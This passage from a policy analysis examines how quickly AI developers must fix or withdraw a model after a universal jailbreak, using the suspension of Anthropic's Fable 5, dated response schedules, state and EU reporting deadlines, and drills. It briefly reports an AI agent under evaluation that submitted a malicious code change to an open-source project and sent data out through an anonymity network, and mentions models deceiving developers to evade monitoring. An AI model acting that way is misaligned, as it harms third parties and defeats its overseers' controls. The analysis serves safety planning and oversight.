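The order's legal basis is also disputed. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (Just Security, 2026) explains that the Commerce Department can privately tell a company that it needs an export licence, and has done so fairly regularly for computer chips going to China. An order covering every foreign national in the world was unprecedented. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground". In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a congressional committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not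 require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman report that Lutnick, in his letter lifting the controls, reserved the government's right to reimpose them if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Those commitments include working with the government on protocols for future models and informing it of malicious activity.

### How long each step took

Anthropic took the models offline less than five hours after the letter, and 18 days passed before the government accepted a fix. The fix itself took at most 18 days to develop. Anthropic doesn't say when the new classifier was ready, but it had trained an earlier one in under an hour. Negotiation, review and testing probably took up much of the 18 days.

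The full response latency is unknown because nobody has disclosed when Amazon's researchers found the technique or, as Kahn notes, when they first contacted Anthropic. If they found it after the launch, the suspension came at most about three and a half days later.

The case also can't show whether 18 days would be fast enough for a universal jailbreak. The order was not based on a published estimate of when risk would cross a threshold, and the two sides disagreed about whether the bypass was serious. According to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan, officials insisted on guardrails that nobody could bypass. In the uplift model, this demand is close to setting the risk threshold at zero, which leaves no response window. The government eventually settled for a classifier that blocks one known technique most of the time.

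Suspending a model makes a slow fix much less dangerous if the jailbreak gives attackers extra help. Suppose the developer in the running example suspends its model on day 3 and restores it on day 21 with a complete fix. Risk peaks at 0.28 successes a year, compared with 0.71 if the model had stayed online until the fix. The jailbreak causes about 0.03 extra successes in total instead of 0.27. If the jailbreak had given attackers no extra help, the same 18 days offline would have prevented only about 0.01 successes and disrupted users just as much.

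Partial restrictions can also be fast. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic decided by 10 June, a day after launch, to change how Fable 5 restricts work on building other AI models. Users had objected that they couldn't see when this safeguard was active. In an earlier case, the government asked Anthropic to cut off one Mythos customer, a global telecommunications company, and a source close to Anthropic says Anthropic did so quickly.

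The clearest timing comes from an incident at an evaluator, AISI, that did not involve a jailbreak. On 28 July, AISI's security monitoring detected data leaving one of its test systems through an anonymity network. The team found that an AI agent under evaluation had submitted a malicious code change to a real open-source project. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had stopped all evaluation runs and isolated the machines. It could act that fast partly because it controlled every copy of the agent and had no customers to consult.

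Anthropic has since published part of a plan for emergencies. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks, it promises to start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it has confirmed the severity. It is also setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock.

### Models that nobody can recall

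A developer can suspend a model only while it controls the computers the model runs on. If it has released the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), it can stop offering downloads and ask other websites to do the same, but anyone who already has a copy can keep using it. They can also ignore a patched version and keep the one the jailbreak works on.

The response latency for those copies is therefore infinite. In the running example, risk would rise to 4.0 successes a year and stay there. Before releasing weights, a developer would have to show that its model stays below the threshold with no safeguards.

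Open models also limit how much suspending a closed model can reduce risk. Suppose an open model gives novices 40% as much help as the jailbroken one. If the developer suspends the jailbroken model and everyone switches to the open one, risk eventually settles at 1.8 successes a year, still above the threshold of one. The suspension removes all the risk that the closed model added, and the developer can't remove the rest.

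The open letter about Fable 5 described Chinese open-weight models as only months behind the best American ones. If so, a suspension keeps a dangerous ability away from attackers for a few months at most. Defenders could still use those months to repair the flaws that a freely available model will soon be able to find. Anthropic had given Mythos to selected companies first so that they could make such repairs, and the order of 12 June interrupted their work too.

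## How is a response plan fitted into the window?

A developer that still controls its model can keep risk under the threshold by fixing the jailbreak or withdrawing the model in time, so its response plan needs a date for each. The withdrawal date matters more because the fix may fail.

Clymer and colleagues argue that the developer they describe could restrict access quickly enough even if nobody found a defence against the new attack. But they set no separate date for deciding whether to withdraw the model, and a developer that spends the whole month on a fix may have no time left to withdraw it.

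### Dividing up the time

The response latency L has five parts:

- **Detection:** the time until the developer notices the jailbreak.
- **Confirmation:** reproducing the jailbreak and rating its severity.
- **Building:** making the fix, for example by retraining a classifier.
- **Testing:** checking that the fix stops variants of the attack and doesn't block too many harmless requests.
- **Rollout:** getting the fix into every product and onto every cloud service that offers the model.

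If each part starts when the one before it ends, L is their sum. Some can overlap, since engineers can start on a fix while colleagues are still arguing about severity. The plan fits if

L + S < W_low

where S is a reserve and W_low is a cautious estimate of the window, such as its tenth percentile. L is uncertain too, so the developer should plan with a value that it expects to beat nearly every time.

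A single reserve of time at the end works better than a little padding in each part, because it can absorb a delay wherever it occurs. If each of the five parts has a 90% chance of finishing on time, and delays are independent, all five finish on time in only 59% of cases.

### Two limits

In the running example, with a threshold of one success a year, L + S cannot exceed about 42 days. The window is that long if safeguards were perfect until the jailbreak appeared, so improving them cannot extend it further.

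For a shorter total, the developer can work out how much risk it may carry beforehand. Solving the formula for W for the earlier level of risk gives

P0 ≤ P1 − (P1 − R*) · exp((m + k1)(L + S))

If the latency is 30 days and there is no reserve, P0 can be at most about 0.32 successes a year. The table converts limits like this into the delay that safeguards must add to each request.

| L + S | Highest risk before the jailbreak | Delay needed per request |
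|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 0.85 | 0.9 days |
| 14 days | 0.70 | 1.2 days |
| 21 days | 0.54 | 1.6 days |
| 30 days | 0.32 | 2.9 days |
| 35 days | 0.19 | 5.1 days |
| 40 days | 0.05 | 18 days |
| 42 days | 0 | Perfect safeguards |

The safeguards in the running example add 4.8 days per request, which is enough for a 30-day latency but not quite enough to keep another five days in reserve. A 40-day latency would require safeguards six times as strong, and responding faster would almost certainly be cheaper than strengthening them that much.

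A developer that needs 60 days would have to shorten L or restrict the release beforehand, because better safeguards can't solve the problem. Admitting only vetted customers would lengthen the window to 60 days if it cut the number of attempts from 20 a year to about 13. Restricting access helps because someone with a jailbreak that gets past the classifiers still needs an account.

These limits use the central estimate for every input. A developer that instead used the cautious 12 days from the earlier comparison as W_low could not fit a 30-day repair into the window, so it would have to restrict or suspend the model before repairing it.

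### A schedule with dates

Suppose the developer cautiously estimates the window at 35 days. A universal jailbreak appears on a public forum on Monday 1 March 2027, and the developer notices it ten days later. The last column gives the annualised risk if nothing has yet stopped the jailbreak.

| Date | Day | Step | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | 0 | The jailbreak appears | 0.20 |
| 11 March | 10 | The developer notices it | 0.45 |
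| 12 March | 11 | Staff confirm it and rate its severity | 0.47 |
| 19 March | 18 | A fix is ready for testing | 0.64 |
| 26 March | 25 | Testing ends | 0.80 |
| 28 March | 27 | The fix reaches every product and cloud service | 0.84 |
| 29 March | 28 | Final check that the fix works | 0.86 |
| 30 March | 29 | Last day to order withdrawal | 0.88 |
| 31 March | 30 | The model must be offline | 0.90 |
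| 5 April | 35 | Risk reaches the threshold | 1.0 |

The latency is 27 days, and the developer controls 17 of them. Risk more than doubles before anyone at the company knows of the jailbreak. If the developer had noticed it two days later, on 13 March, the fix would have arrived too late for the final check on 29 March.

The plan sets the withdrawal date by counting back from 5 April. It keeps five days in reserve, in case the window is shorter than estimated or a cloud service is slow to act, so the model must be offline by 31 March. It also allows one day for the shutdown. Anthropic took Fable 5 offline in less than five hours, but a developer can't assume all its partners will be as fast. Without the reserve, the model could stay online until 4 April.

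A temporary restriction would give the developer more time to carry out the plan. If it moved everyone on 12 March to a weaker model that gave novices 40% as much help, risk would not reach the threshold until about 2 June.

The best day to withdraw the model is also earlier than the last permissible one. If the developer suspended the model on 12 March and restored it with the fix on 28 March, the jailbreak would cause about 0.13 extra successes, compared with 0.34 if the model stayed online until the fix. The developer has to weigh that difference against 16 days of disruption for users who aren't exploiting the jailbreak.

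All these dates assume that novices stop making progress when they lose access. If about a third of them had saved every answer they still needed, risk would cross the threshold even with the model offline from 31 March.

### Who can order a withdrawal

Someone has to be able to give the order on 30 March without first calling a board meeting. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) is a voluntary code that developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models can sign to show that they comply with EU law. Under its default division of responsibilities, senior executives who also run core business activities, such as the head of research or the head of product, manage the response to serious incidents. A different executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors the response and must not be responsible for those core business activities.

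This default puts the person whose own product would go offline in charge of the response. That person knows the product best but also has the most reason to wait another day for the fix. A developer could let either executive order a withdrawal alone, but require both to agree to keep the model online past the deadline.

Both need deputies, because in 2027 the testing in the schedule ends on Good Friday and the final check falls on Easter Monday. Contracts with cloud services should also require them to cut off access within a stated number of hours of a request made at any time.

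### When to recalculate the window

A developer should recalculate W whenever it learns something that changes an input. The table shows how much fairly ordinary news changes the window in the running example.

| New evidence | Response window |
|---|---|
| None | 35 days |
| Safeguards add 10 days per request instead of 4.8 | 38 days |
| A new tool makes each answer 20% more useful | 27 days |
| Threat experts expect 25 attempts a year instead of 20 | 25 days |
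| Safeguards add only 2 days per request | 25 days |
| Risk is still 0.5 after an earlier jailbreak | 23 days |

None of the four pieces of bad news is dramatic, but any one of them leaves too little time for the schedule above. Good news about safeguards lengthens the window much less than bad news shortens it, because the window is already close to its 42-day maximum.

The Code has a similar list of triggers. Before release, a developer that has signed it must give the EU's AI Office a report that explains why the model's risks are acceptable and names the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. The developer must update the report if the justification is "materially undermined", for example by new tools, further training, more computing power for each answer, or serious incidents or near misses. The incidents and near misses may involve a similar model, so a universal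 jailbreak of a competitor's product could be reason enough to recalculate.

The Code is much less exact about speed. The developer should finish the update within "a reasonable amount of time" and then has five business days to share it with the AI Office. Those five days start only when the developer has formally approved the update, so slow internal approval does not break a fixed deadline. For its most capable models, a developer must usually also send an updated report every six months, an interval several times longer than any window in the table.

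If testing continues throughout the deployment, the developer has an up-to-date estimate on the day a jailbreak appears. It can then refine the estimate for that particular jailbreak, which may work on only some requests. Extending the schedule on that basis in the first few days would be unwise, though, because someone may still improve the jailbreak.

### What developers have promised

Few published commitments state a number of days, and those that do start counting at different points.

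| Source | Action | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Clymer and colleagues, for a hypothetical developer | Bring risk back under control | One month |
| Anthropic's scaling policy of May 2025 | Identify and fix jailbreaks | "Promptly enough" |
| Anthropic's safeguards report of 2025 | Investigate and correct a change that weakens the report's argument | 30 days |
| Anthropic's announcement on redeploying Fable 5 | Start preliminary mitigations for the severest jailbreaks | Immediately after confirming severity |
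| The same announcement | Tell the government about significant jailbreaks | "Quickly" |
| Anthropic's draft severity scale | Respond to a jailbreak at each level | None stated |
| European Commission's Code | Restrict, withdraw or recall a model whose risk is unacceptable | "As necessary" |

As written, Anthropic's promise of immediate action is the strongest of these. In the schedule above, it would require the company to start on 12 March. But it doesn't limit how long confirmation may take, and a company and a government can disagree about severity for weeks, as they did over Fable 5. It also sets a time for starting preliminary measures but not for having them working.

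The promise applies only to the most severe jailbreaks, such as those already causing devastating damage, but a response window is most useful before such damage occurs. In the running example, risk usually crosses the threshold before any attack succeeds, so a developer that waited for visible damage before treating a jailbreak as critical would probably miss the deadline.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, is organised around a safety roadmap and regular risk reports. It has no separate chapter on responding to jailbreaks.

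The Code comes closest to the idea of a response window, though it gives no number. It requires a developer to act if risks are unacceptable or if it is "reasonably foreseeable" that they soon will be. A developer that had calculated a crossing date could hardly argue that it had not foreseen the crossing. The safety margin it requires must also allow for someone getting around the safeguards.

A more useful promise would state when the response period starts, what counts as a finished fix, and what the developer will do if it misses the deadline. For instance, a developer could promise to suspend a model 20 days after the first credible report of a universal jailbreak unless an outside tester has confirmed a fix. This would still not cover the time before the first report, whose length no company can guarantee.

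### Legal reporting deadlines

Laws in California, New York and the EU set deadlines for reporting serious incidents to the authorities, but a jailbreak alone would not normally trigger them.

The State of California's *California SB 53* (2025) requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

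- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer in order to evade controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

The first three require actual harm. The 24-hour rule doesn't change this, because it covers only events that already qualify as critical safety incidents. A universal jailbreak that nobody has yet used therefore appears to fall outside the law, however dangerous it is. The law's definition is narrower than the California State Senate's press release might suggest, since the release gives "model-enabled CBRN threats" (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) as an example.

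The fourth kind requires no injury, so it might cover some jailbreaks. If a jailbreak made a model disguise its answers from the developer's monitoring, a regulator could argue that the model had used deception to evade that monitoring. The developer could reply that the user did the deceiving. The definition doesn't specify who has to start the deception.

Even real harm may not count as a reportable incident. A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Expert-level assistance from the model is enough in the case of weapons, but in a cyberattack the model must have acted without meaningful human oversight. If a person directed a jailbroken model through a cyberattack that did more than $1 billion in damage, the attack might therefore not be reportable.

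New York's RAISE Act uses the same definitions but a shorter deadline. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), gives developers 72 hours to report, compared with 15 days in California, a difference also highlighted in Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). That period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, so a developer can't delay the deadline by postponing its formal conclusion.

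In the EU, the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents. The European Commission's Code sets the deadlines for an initial report, counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved:

- 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach;
- 10 days for a death;
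- 15 days for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights.

A report is required only if harm has occurred, but a reasonable suspicion that the model caused it is enough. The first report must describe the harm and the planned response. An analysis of how the attacker bypassed the safeguards can follow in updates, due at least every four weeks, or in a final report, due within 60 days of the incident's resolution. The European Commission issued a form for these reports in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* cautions that the Commission's separate draft guidance on incidents covers only high-risk AI systems, under a different article of the Act.

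Under the Code, the developer may have to update its report on the model after a near miss, even if the jailbreak caused no harm.

Suppose that, on 20 March in the schedule above, the developer learns that an attacker used expert-level help from the jailbroken model in a chemical attack that killed two people and seriously injured sixty. Several deadlines would then fall inside the response window:

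| Deadline | Rule |
|---|---|
| 21 March | California and New York, if the incident still poses an imminent danger |
| 23 March | New York, 72 hours |
| 30 March | EU Code, 10 days for a death |
| 4 April | California, 15 days |

The same few people would probably have to write these reports and help repair the model. A plan should assign the reports to someone else in advance, since the deadlines don't give the developer extra time to fix the jailbreak.

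The Code also limits how long a developer can stop outside evaluators from publishing a jailbreak. The limit is 30 business days after the developer learns of their findings, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for example because publication would materially increase the risk. Thirty business days is about six weeks, longer than the 35-day window, so the developer can finish its fix before the public learns of the method, provided nobody else finds the jailbreak. But if an attacker finds it in the first week, risk could cross the threshold while the evaluator is still waiting to publish.

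The state laws may discourage precise promises. Both require large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. In New York, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A company that writes "within ten days" into its framework risks a penalty if it takes longer, and it can largely avoid that risk by writing "promptly" instead. The New York office that will administer the law can consider further reporting requirements, so it might be able to ask for response times without new legislation.

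### Drills

Clymer and colleagues recommend that developers hold "drills" before deployment to practise responding to new risks. They mention this only in a footnote, but without drills, the developer's stated policy is the only evidence in their safety case that the developer will act within a month.

A realistic drill has to include detection. The developer could give a trusted outsider a test copy of the model with weakened safeguards and ask them to use or report a working jailbreak through the normal channels. The response team would not know it was a drill. The organisers would record when someone noticed, when staff confirmed the jailbreak, and when a tested fix was ready. If they announced the drill beforehand, they would measure only the later parts of L and miss the ten-day delay that took up the most time in the schedule above.

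The developer should rehearse withdrawal separately, because it may never have withdrawn a model. Staff can switch off a test model on every platform, including those run by partners, and measure how long the last platform takes to stop serving it. They can also test whether the person with authority to order a withdrawal can be reached by phone on a Sunday night.

Drills can give false confidence if a company runs them when it is unusually well prepared. In the month before it launched Fable 5, Anthropic moved staff from other teams and doubled the number of people working on the model's cyber safeguards. If such staff return to their old jobs after a launch, the company will respond more slowly to a jailbreak six months later than it did in a drill during the launch.

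A few successful drills also prove little. A developer would need 29 successes in a row to show with 95% confidence that it meets its deadline at least nine times in ten, which would take almost two and a half years at one drill a month. Staff could practise shorter steps, such as confirming a jailbreak or retraining a classifier, every week and run the full unannounced drill a few times a year.
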